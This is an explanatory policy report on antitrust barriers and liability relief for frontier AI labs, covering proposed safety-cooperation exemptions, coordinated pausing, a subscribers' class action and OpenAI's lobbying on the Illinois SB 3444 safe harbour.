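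In 2014 companies were reluctant to warn competitors about hackers because their lawyers feared antitrust claims. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a statement that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. The statement did not bind private plaintiffs, and 20 months later Congress passed the 2015 Act. Under one of its clauses, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another counter them, for a cybersecurity purpose. Just Security concedes that the clause may not have changed what was legal very much, but says it made the legal limits far clearer.

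The AI drafts reuse the 2015 Act's opening formula and several of its definitions. The Act does not protect exchanges of customer lists or of information about future competitive planning. The AI drafts drop both exclusions, presumably because labs can hardly trace distillers without discussing customers, or plan a delay without discussing their plans. A separate section of the 2015 Act protects companies from other kinds of lawsuit over the information they share. None of the AI drafts copies that section, although it would have been the obvious model for wider liability relief.

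Another difference is that the 2015 Act has an expiry date, while the AI exemption would last until Congress repealed it. The Act was close to expiring in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A House discussion draft would extend it through fiscal 2035, but ArcaMax reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal.

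The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, whose first version dates from 1984, gives weaker protection. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins recovers only the actual loss, not three times that amount. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict how the partners market their own products, so it might protect two labs that built a shared testing centre but probably not an agreement to postpone releases. The AI drafts also require notice, but without the publication in the *Federal Register* that the 1984 law provides for. Just Security considers the Act a poor fit for urgent security work, which seldom starts with a formal contract.

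Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to the delay clause. The 1950 act lets the president steer industry for national defence, and section 708 allows competitors to act together under a government-sponsored "voluntary agreement". Officials must first find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and they chair the meetings where the companies work out terms. The Attorney General must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The agreement expires after a fixed term unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

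Like section 708, the delay clause provides an affirmative defence that covers joint action as well as discussions. The main difference is that under section 708 the government starts the process and approves the result, whereas under the Banks–Schiff bill the labs decide for themselves and send a letter. Amodei's first preference in September, that the government mediate discussions between labs, is closer to section 708 than to the bill.

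### Who wanted the exemption?

The sponsors mostly talk about China. In their July 23 releases, Senator Adam Schiff warns of foreign adversaries who steal American AI and weaponise it, and Senator Jim Banks warns of Communist China closing the gap. Banks's office describes a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures", but never mentions that labs could jointly delay their models. Schiff's office does mention this, as a power to delay or limit the deployment of "high-risk AI models". The clause is broader than that description, because it also covers training and development and is not limited to high-risk models.

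Google is the only frontier developer among the supporters that Schiff's office lists. John Connell, its head of government affairs in the US and Canada, welcomed "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks. Google publicly supports the bill, which includes the delay clause, but Connell did not mention delays, so his statement is not evidence that the company wanted that clause in particular.

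Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI are not on the list of supporters, but they may have supported the bill privately, stayed neutral or disliked it. Several advocacy groups that worry about catastrophic risk did endorse it, including Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but they had their own reasons to want labs to be able to slow down.

The best-documented contribution to the bill's text came from outside the industry. The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute in 2025, and that the institute later gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill. The article does not say which clauses came from them.

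The labs had complained about the problem. The same article says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had called for government action on antitrust barriers for years, though such calls can be for much less than an exemption, as Anthropic's 2023 request for guidance was. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, gave the most specific account in testimony. He said that the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. The information clause would solve that difficulty, but in the quoted testimony he does not say that he wants the bill. Amodei's essay could not have prompted the proposal, since Latta's draft is almost three months older.

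Law360's report that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" is the strongest sign of a direct request. The companies may have wanted more than the Banks–Schiff bill, which would already give them a way to pursue a coordinated slowdown, or "broad" may be the reporter's word for much the same thing. The Trump administration dismissed their bid as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading labs wanted protection from competitors. In April, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The two positions are compatible because the bill's information clause would be enough to keep that promise, while the delay clause would let the leading labs stop racing one another.

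## Would safety cooperation be illegal without an exemption?

Under existing antitrust law, labs can probably warn one another about threats and agree on common safety tests, as long as they don't discuss their commercial plans. An agreement to delay a release is much riskier legally, and a private agreement to limit how fast models improve would probably be illegal. These predictions are based on cases from other industries, because no court has yet decided such a case about AI labs.

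### Sharing information about threats

If one lab found prompts that made its model write working malware and warned a rival whose model probably had the same weakness, a court would apply the rule of reason, because the labs had not agreed to sell less, charge more or stay out of a market. The warning would almost certainly be legal, since it would improve both products and leave the labs free to compete. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. He also sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 cybersecurity law already protects part of the research that labs would want to share.

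The risk comes from other information the labs share. If the engineer who sends the warning adds that the fix will delay the next model until May, the rival can relax its own schedule. Felstead notes that exchanging future prices, product strategies or customer data can help companies collude even without a formal agreement. Access to an unreleased model raises a similar problem, because a competitor can use it to judge how strong the next product will be. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared regulators.

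Lawyers can reduce this risk with ordinary precautions, such as keeping sales staff out of the calls, removing dates and prices from reports, and sending the reports through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025 but has published few details of how the agreement works.

### Agreeing on common safety tests

Competitors routinely agree on technical standards. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, counts about 600 private standard-setting organisations in the United States, in areas ranging from building codes to electrical equipment in nuclear plants. Hovenkamp notes that in the 1960s the Supreme Court came close to treating private safety standards as illegal per se. Courts now apply the rule of reason unless the standard is a cover for a cartel.

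His main example is *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators challenged a standards body that had rejected its design, and lost. The court required a challenger to show either that the body had discriminated against it compared with its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Labs that ran every new model through the same tests of whether it helps people make biological weapons, and published the scores, should easily defeat such a challenge.

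Labs could still face antitrust liability if they rigged safety tests against competitors. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes inside a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, regardless of the product's merits. In *Hydrolevel*, a company's competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove the company's valve. An AI equivalent might be a test that costs $20 million per model for no good reason. Google could easily pay that, but a smaller developer such as Cohere might not be able to. Labs could lower the risk by having outsiders write the tests and giving smaller developers a vote.

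The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some extra protection. Felstead expects it to cover labs that jointly design methods for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. But the Act protects people "making or performing a contract" for a joint venture, so an informal understanding between research teams might not qualify. Since 2004 the Act has also covered standards organisations, but that provision doesn't protect their member companies.

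### Agreeing to delay a release

Labs can agree on a common test without agreeing on what happens when a model fails it. If they also promise one another to hold back a model that fails, they have agreed to limit output, as the two labs in the earlier example did when they agreed to wait until June.

Much depends on how the labs arrange the delay. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assesses four versions:

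- **Voluntary pauses.** The labs promise nothing and respond only to public pressure. The antitrust risk is low, because courts do not treat competitors as conspirators merely for acting alike.
- **A contract.** The labs commit to outside testing, to notifying one another and to pausing. A court could well condemn this as illegal per se.
- **A shared auditor.** Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. This is easier to defend, because an outsider applies a fixed test, but one lab's failure still keeps another lab's product off the market.
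- **A legal requirement.** The labs pause because a law tells them to, which does not violate antitrust law.

Labs using a shared auditor could compare themselves to the sports league in the *NCAA* case, but the comparison is weak because labs sell AI models without coordinating their releases. They could make a better argument from Hovenkamp's account of standards bodies, under which members may agree not to deploy a product the body has identified as unsafe.

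On that reasoning, the two labs in the example would have a respectable defence for holding back models that had both failed an agreed test. But the fixed date would weaken that defence, because a real standard would let each lab release its model as soon as its own safeguards passed, even in April. A promise to wait until June regardless has less to do with safety than with protecting each lab from being overtaken by the other.

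OpenAI's charter raises the same issue. As Felstead quotes it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might be an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that such an arrangement may never come about.

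### Agreeing to limit the pace of progress

An agreed delay applies to particular models and can end when their safeguards work, but a limit on the pace of progress would also apply to models that nobody has tested or found dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Suppose the four leading labs agreed that, in any year, none of them would train a model with more than three times the computing power of its last one. They would be agreeing not to compete on quality, which is what customers most want from them.

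Hovenkamp doubts that courts would accept a bare private agreement to restrain innovation, though he says "a sufficiently powerful threat" might change their minds. He objects that competitors would choose the amount of innovation that earns them the most, which would almost certainly be well below what is best for the public.

In one case he cites, the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association in 1969 for conspiring to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The defendants settled, so no court decided whether the agreement was illegal. But the government was willing to treat a slowdown in research as a restraint of trade, even though nobody had fixed prices.

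The labs could reply that the car makers delayed a safety technology, while a slowdown in AI would allow time to develop one. That distinction has moral force, but in the engineers' case the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition is too dangerous for an industry. An agreed limit on the pace of development would also be hard to enforce safely. Each lab would want proof that its rivals were complying, so the labs would have to reveal how quickly their unreleased models were improving, which is some of the most commercially sensitive information they have.

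### Routes that need no new statute

Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, describes four existing paths to joint safety work, which differ in how much protection and oversight they offer. Other lawyers' suggestions differ in the same ways. A standards body, or a research venture registered under the 1984 law, would suit shared tests. Careful labs would want to involve the government in anything that resembles a delay.

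Labs could start by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department generally answers that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided the procedure because they fear the last answer, which would leave them with no assurance after they had described their plan to the enforcers and perhaps invited an investigation.

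Even a favourable letter leaves customers free to sue. It states only the department's present intention, so the department can change its mind. It also covers only the conduct that the companies described. If the two labs got a letter about a delay until June and then extended the delay to September, they could not rely on it for the extra months. An answer that arrives after the planned release date is also of little use.

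New guidelines could help several labs at once. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Felstead sees a chance of a replacement because Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, was FTC chair by March 2026. Merely restoring the old text would achieve little. It presumed a collaboration lawful if the partners together had no more than 20 percent of the market, or, for research, if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. The leading labs together would probably meet neither condition. New guidelines would need conditions suited to AI, such as a published test, an outside auditor and an end date.

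The labs could get stronger protection from a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but only if the government set one up. That seems unlikely under President Trump, who rejected the labs' calls for regulation in September.

### Would guidance be enough?

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, a report of antitrust experts' answers to almost exactly this question. It says most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The report doesn't name the respondents or say how many there were, so it is more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

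Several respondents distrusted exemptions in general. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another expected Congress to write a single rule that would fit badly. A third worried that new technology would soon make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. One respondent wanted regulation in advance, arguing that developers' own incentives had already failed. At least one was open to either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid "a slippery slope".

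One respondent objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that the engineers' case arguably forbids courts to do so and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite the same defence for many other social goals. Yet this respondent preferred guidance to an exemption. Guidance might not protect labs that want to delay a release, because if precedent does forbid the safety defence, guidance cannot restore it, and customers could still win in court even if the agencies sympathised with the labs. Guidance would be much more useful for warnings and tests, where the labs would probably win anyway and mainly need reassurance.

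According to Hovenkamp, former FTC chair Lina Khan believes that existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. He replies that they would do so after the harm occurs, and that if this worked well enough, industries would not need so many safety standards in advance.

Other critics doubt the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Hanley and Rao assume that labs can hold useful talks without an exemption, which is plausible. But an agreement to delay could still be legally dangerous, even if labs have selfish reasons for wanting an exemption.

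Felstead is the main scholar arguing that uncertainty deters useful cooperation. He thinks a lab's general counsel cares less about whether the lab would eventually win than about whether it wants to spend years in court. The Frontier Model Forum's testimony that its members had avoided discussing how to counter distillation supports him. But this fear did not stop the joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind that OpenAI disclosed in September, as Yildirim reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). It may still stop the most sensitive cooperation, and outsiders can't easily measure work that never started.

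Like the sceptics, Felstead opposes a general exemption. He would let labs restrict output only to reduce a demonstrated risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. But he wants Congress to write that exception into the 1984 law, while most of the Chamber's respondents don't want Congress involved. Congress may not pass one anyway. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate.

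### The subscribers' suit

The September class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, gives a court its first chance to consider some of these questions. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They sued in federal court in Northern California and asked for a jury trial.

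Their theory of harm is that subscribers pay for a service that competition keeps improving, so an agreement to improve it more slowly gives them less for their money. As a hypothetical example, if a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for six months, the loss would be $120 million before damages are trebled.

The plaintiffs date most of the alleged agreement to September 12, but they trace its beginnings to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This was apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter, which more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed, according to the AI Futures Project. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs also accept that any lab may slow down on its own.

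No ruling has been reported, so the case is probably still at an early stage. The plaintiffs will first have to persuade the judge that they have plausibly alleged an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Musk's comment that "Dario is right" is hardly a promise. OpenAI's confirmation that the companies worked together is better evidence, but they may only have compared test results.

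The plaintiffs also have difficulty showing injury. They sued six days after the essay appeared, when they could hardly have shown that any model was late. They can seek an injunction against a threatened loss, but damages require an actual loss. They might now cite the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November, but they would have to connect it to an agreement with rivals, and Anthropic presents the delay as its own decision.

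Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users at an early stage. The claim concerned a deal that made OpenAI rely on Microsoft's cloud computing. The ruling may not help the labs much, because courts are generally more lenient towards deals between a supplier and its customer than towards deals between competitors.

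### When is lobbying together protected?

The labs are likely to argue that much of what they said was addressed to the government. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named for two Supreme Court cases, protects such requests from antitrust liability. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned publicly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint attempts to persuade a legislature or the executive, whatever their motive. *Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to coal companies and a union that had lobbied federal officials. The main exception is for shams, such as a string of baseless objections meant to obstruct a rival rather than to win.

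The doctrine should protect Amodei's request for a waiver, Altman's support for a federal framework and the employees' letter. The labs could also jointly lobby Congress for a legal limit on the pace of AI development. But this defence would probably not end the lawsuit, because the plaintiffs challenge the alleged agreement among the companies, not the lobbying.

Antitrust law distinguishes a slowdown that Congress imposes because the labs lobbied for it from one that the labs agree on among themselves while they wait for Congress, even though customers get slower progress either way. The Supreme Court enforced this distinction in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, had agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in and passed the increase, but the Court still held the boycott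 illegal per se because the lawyers had used a restraint of trade to obtain the law. Labs that jointly withheld their models until Congress passed a safety bill would be in much the same position.

The labs also could not protect a private agreement to limit the pace of AI development on the grounds that governments might later adopt the limit. In *Allied Tube*, steel companies made a similar argument about their efforts to influence a private fire-safety code, which many states and cities adopt as law. The Supreme Court rejected it because the companies had distorted the process of a private association whose members had a financial interest in the outcome.

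In *Pennington*, the Court noted that a trial judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct, if the evidence is relevant and not unduly prejudicial. The plaintiffs might therefore be able to use Amodei's essay as evidence even if it counts as protected lobbying.

The lawsuit supports the labs' claim that slowing down together could get them sued, since it was filed in less than a week. It is much weaker evidence that they would lose, and it is little evidence of the risk of sharing warnings or agreeing on tests, because the plaintiffs object to slower progress. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal records of the joint safety work, and that alone might make the labs more cautious. If the judge dismisses it because there was no agreement, the labs will know that they can praise one another's essays, but whether they can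 agree to a delay will remain unresolved.

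## What has OpenAI asked for on liability for harm?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for "liability protections" in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over large disasters, but a month later it disavowed that provision. In its June 2026 federal proposal, OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" but asks Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. In none of these cases did OpenAI clearly ask for protection from an ordinary injury suit, such as the one over chlorine gas, although its 2025 wording is loose enough to include it.

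### The Illinois bill

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions.

A critical harm has to be very large: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or "materially enabled" it in one of two ways:

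- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts "with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Crimes of negligence count, as well as crimes of intent or recklessness.

News summaries tend to report how large the harm must be for the protection to apply but omit the other conditions. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) mentions weapons only as one of the cases the protection includes. If a gang directed a model step by step in an attack that shut down a dozen hospitals, the bill would not protect the developer, however many patients died, because people directed the attack and used none of the listed weapons. The developer could claim the protection if an AI agent carried out the same attack on its own.

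The definition does not require the injuries to come from a single incident, so in one respect it is broader than it looks. A developer could argue that 100 separate poisonings, all following advice from the same chatbot, add up to one critical harm. A court might well reject this argument, since a user who asks a question and acts on the answer is arguably intervening, but the drafters could easily have ruled it out.

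The bill defines a developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that only builds products on someone else's model would get no liability relief.

### What would a developer have to do?

To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents. The first is a safety and security protocol, which summarises how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would concern it, what safeguards it uses and how it secures unreleased models. The second is a transparency report, published with each new model, which summarises the test results and what the developer did about them.

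The bill sets no minimum standard for the tests or the safeguards. The protocol must state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the risks, so a developer could say that none will. The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this would let a developer keep its protection even if it ignored its own plan for monitoring the model after release. The developer also would not need new documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

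A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency examine its models. Complying with another state's similar safety law would also count. The Act, including the protection, would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

Developers would lose the protection if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that was merely careless would stay protected. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this standard is uncommon for highly dangerous activities, where liability typically does not depend on fault. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills,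 called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

The bill's text supports Weil's description of an exchange. The bill has no penalty for failing to publish, as Munis notes, because it does not require anyone to publish. A lab that produced neither document would remain as liable as before.

### Who could sue before the bill, and who after?

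Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to help make a nerve agent and releases it in a Chicago railway station, killing 20 people and seriously injuring 150. The lab had published both documents and followed its protocol. But its staff had tested the safeguards only in English, and the group wrote its requests in another language. This was careless, though nobody at the lab knew that the safeguards failed in other languages.

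| Possible plaintiff | Claim against the lab without the bill | Claim against the lab with the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously injured people and the families of the dead | Negligence; strict liability if the model is a product | Only if the lab acted intentionally or recklessly |
| Insurers that paid those victims | Can try to recover what they paid | Same restriction as the victims |
| People with minor injuries | Negligence; strict liability if the model is a product | Perhaps unaffected, because the definition counts only death and serious injury |
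| The station's owner, with $40 million of damage | Negligence; strict liability if the model is a product | Perhaps unaffected, because the property damage is below $1 billion |

Even without the bill, the victims could easily lose. The lab would argue that the terrorists caused the deaths and that it could not have foreseen the attack. But the families would have a chance to persuade a jury that a careful company would have tested other languages. If claims for the 170 dead and seriously injured averaged $5 million, they would account for $850 million.

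Under the bill, those claims would almost certainly fail. The clause does not limit who is suing or on what legal theory, so it covers private suits. An Illinois statute could not block a federal claim or one governed by another state's law, but most of the victims would probably depend on Illinois law. They could still sue the terrorists, but the terrorists probably could not pay $850 million.

The families' best evidence would be an internal message showing that managers knew about the gap and released the model anyway. The bill does not specify whether the families would have to prove recklessness or the lab would have to disprove it. Lior expected proving intent to be "very hard".

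Because of the threshold, a worse disaster would cost the lab less. If the same attack had killed or seriously injured 90 people, the bill would not apply and the lab would face $450 million in claims. With 170 victims, the bill would apply and the lab would owe them nothing.

SB 3444 would also let a lab present its published safety documents as a defence, whereas publishing them usually makes it easier to hold the lab to them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety policies. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* points out that such policies create a public record that can help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. Under a law of that kind, the families could quote the lab's promises against it.

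There is a respectable case for limiting liability for catastrophes, since one disaster could cost more than a company or its insurers can pay. Congress limited nuclear operators' liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 but also required them to carry insurance to compensate victims. SB 3444 provides no insurance or fund for victims.

### Did OpenAI ask for the protection?

OpenAI at least supported the bill. Munis quotes a statement in which an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the approach would reduce "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The company also testified in favour of the bill.

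OpenAI probably initiated the Illinois bill. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reported from the April hearing that the measure was "an initiative of OpenAI". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes the same words to the bill's sponsor. Illinois legislators usually use that phrase for an organisation that brought them a bill, so it is good evidence that OpenAI started the process, but it does not establish who wrote the liability clause.

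SB 3444's alternative routes to protection also resemble OpenAI's earlier lobbying. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating other democratic governments' rules. It cited its plan to sign the EU code and its commitment to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models. The bill would accept either kind of commitment. However, when discussing those commitments in the letter, OpenAI recommended consistent rules and did not mention protection from lawsuits.

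Critics attacked the bill as soon as OpenAI's support became known. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer. Anthropic also opposed the bill.

In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She wrote that OpenAI had been "silent on the provision" and that some people had taken this as an endorsement of having no liability.

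This explanation is only partly plausible. OpenAI had spent months asking states to recognise federal and European rules, and a company can support a bill despite disliking one clause. But the safe harbour is the core of SB 3444. The EU code and the federal agreement appear in the bill only as ways to qualify for this protection, and without it a developer would have no reason to publish anything. OpenAI could therefore hardly have supported the rest of the bill while taking no position on the safe harbour.

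It is fairest to say that OpenAI backed liability relief for catastrophes in April and withdrew its backing in May. Shakeel Hashim, whose Transformer article broke the news of the testimony, was unsure why OpenAI had changed its position. He suggested that it might newly appreciate the stakes, or that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, might be "simply reading the room".

The bill never came close to passing. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists three extensions of a committee deadline. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee without a recorded vote.

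By then OpenAI had endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which emerged from negotiations involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that the bill would require AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. He mentions no protection from lawsuits. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore that clear rules on safety and "accountability" were increasingly important.

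Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI ended up supporting mandatory audits in the state where, three months earlier, it had supported a bill with no mandatory duties.

### The 2025 request to the White House

OpenAI had also linked cooperation with the government to protection from liability before the Illinois bill. In March 2025, Lehane (2025) responded on the company's behalf to the Trump administration's request for AI Action Plan proposals, in a 15-page submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

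The submission proposes a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, which the Commerce Department would oversee. Among other things, the government would give participating companies "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". The submission gives SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed the year before, as an example of such a regulation. OpenAI wrote that the aim was to free companies from the "regulatory uncertainty created by some state-based liability regimes".

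On the narrower of two possible readings of this request, OpenAI wanted relief only from state laws written specifically for frontier AI. OpenAI made the proposal under the heading of preemption, complained about 781 AI bills pending in the states, and gave a safety bill, SB 1047, as its example. That bill would have let California's attorney general sue developers over some serious harms, so OpenAI could naturally have called it a liability regime.

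On the broad reading, OpenAI also wanted protection from ordinary injury suits. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so they are "state-based liability regimes" too. The request for "liability protections including preemption" also implies protections other than preemption, though the submission never identifies them.

The narrow reading is more likely, because the submission does not mention product liability or injured customers. But a legislator who wanted to give AI companies much wider protection could have quoted OpenAI's wording in support. Lehane used almost the same phrase in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), so the wording was not a drafting slip.

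In return, companies would give the government "access, where appropriate" and information about their models' risks and capabilities. All of this would be "purely voluntary and optional". OpenAI had already agreed in 2024 to let the federal AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test its models, so it would have given up little under the deal. Participating companies would also get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information they shared.

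A critic could make the same complaint about this exchange as Weil made about the Illinois bill. OpenAI's answer was that state laws could weaken the United States in its competition with China, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. This is a reasonable objection to many differing state safety rules, but a weaker argument for limiting injury suits. A Chinese company that sells a dangerous product in Illinois can also be sued there, although the victims may struggle to collect.

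The White House could not have granted the main request by itself. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. Still, the submission is the clearest case of OpenAI asking for liability relief in its own name, because it is a dated document addressed to a government office and contains the words "liability protections".

### What Altman told the Senate in 2023

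OpenAI had taken a different position two years earlier. On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he did not think Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, was the right framework for AI. He did not use the hearing to ask Congress for immunity.

Senator Hawley suggested a federal law guaranteeing people harmed by AI the right to sue. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue under existing laws and agreed that clearer rules for the technology would be good. He did not ask for relief or endorse Hawley's idea in that reply. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a person harmed by OpenAI's product could sue the company, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise.

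Altman's testimony is sometimes a useful contrast with OpenAI's later requests, but it is weak evidence of a considered policy. He was improvising answers to senators' questions, and families had not yet begun suing OpenAI over deaths.

### The federal proposal of 2026

OpenAI set out its federal position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, less than three weeks after Niedermeyer's testimony became public. Altman met congressional leaders the same week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated reading of the proposal, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

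The proposal would require frontier developers to assess severe risks, hire outside auditors, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI wants the law to keep developers accountable for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors". SB 3444 would have done nearly the opposite by removing developers' accountability for such harms.

Read together with the May testimony, the sentence is a fairly clear public commitment against the Illinois approach. But because of the word "blanket", OpenAI could later support a federal safe harbour with stricter conditions, such as passing an outside audit, without contradicting itself. SB 3444's supporters could also have denied that it was a blanket safe harbour, since its protection had conditions.

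OpenAI still wants Congress to preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a federal framework is in place. *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* describes this as an exchange in which developers accept real duties and Congress replaces the state laws, and suggests it could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details are good. OpenAI is offering more than it did in 2025, when participation would have been voluntary.

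The effect of such a deal on injury suits would depend on how Congress worded it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law displacing state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked many suits by injured patients, because a jury's verdict can act as a requirement. A similarly worded federal AI law might prevent the families in the nerve agent example from arguing that the lab should have tested more languages. A savings clause preserving injury claims would avoid this. OpenAI's sentence about preserving accountability is consistent with such a clause, but OpenAI does not ask for one in the proposal.

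The proposal includes one other limited protection. OpenAI wants the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before release, but if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This most naturally means that the government could not punish the developer for going ahead. It would be a stretch to read it as barring lawsuits by people the model later injured, especially as the proposal leaves developers "responsible for deployment decisions".

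In the same document, OpenAI asked for a second kind of relief, "legal certainty" so that developers could collaborate on safety by sharing threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. OpenAI did not mention antitrust law, but that is the most obvious source of the uncertainty. Three months later, Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption.

In July, Lehane (2026) argued for more testing in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, and did not ask for any limit on lawsuits over injuries. He wrote that CAISI could shift the emphasis towards "preventing harm before it occurs, rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Someone suspicious of OpenAI could take this as a hint that it wants weaker liability, but testing before release is compatible with lawsuits after an injury.

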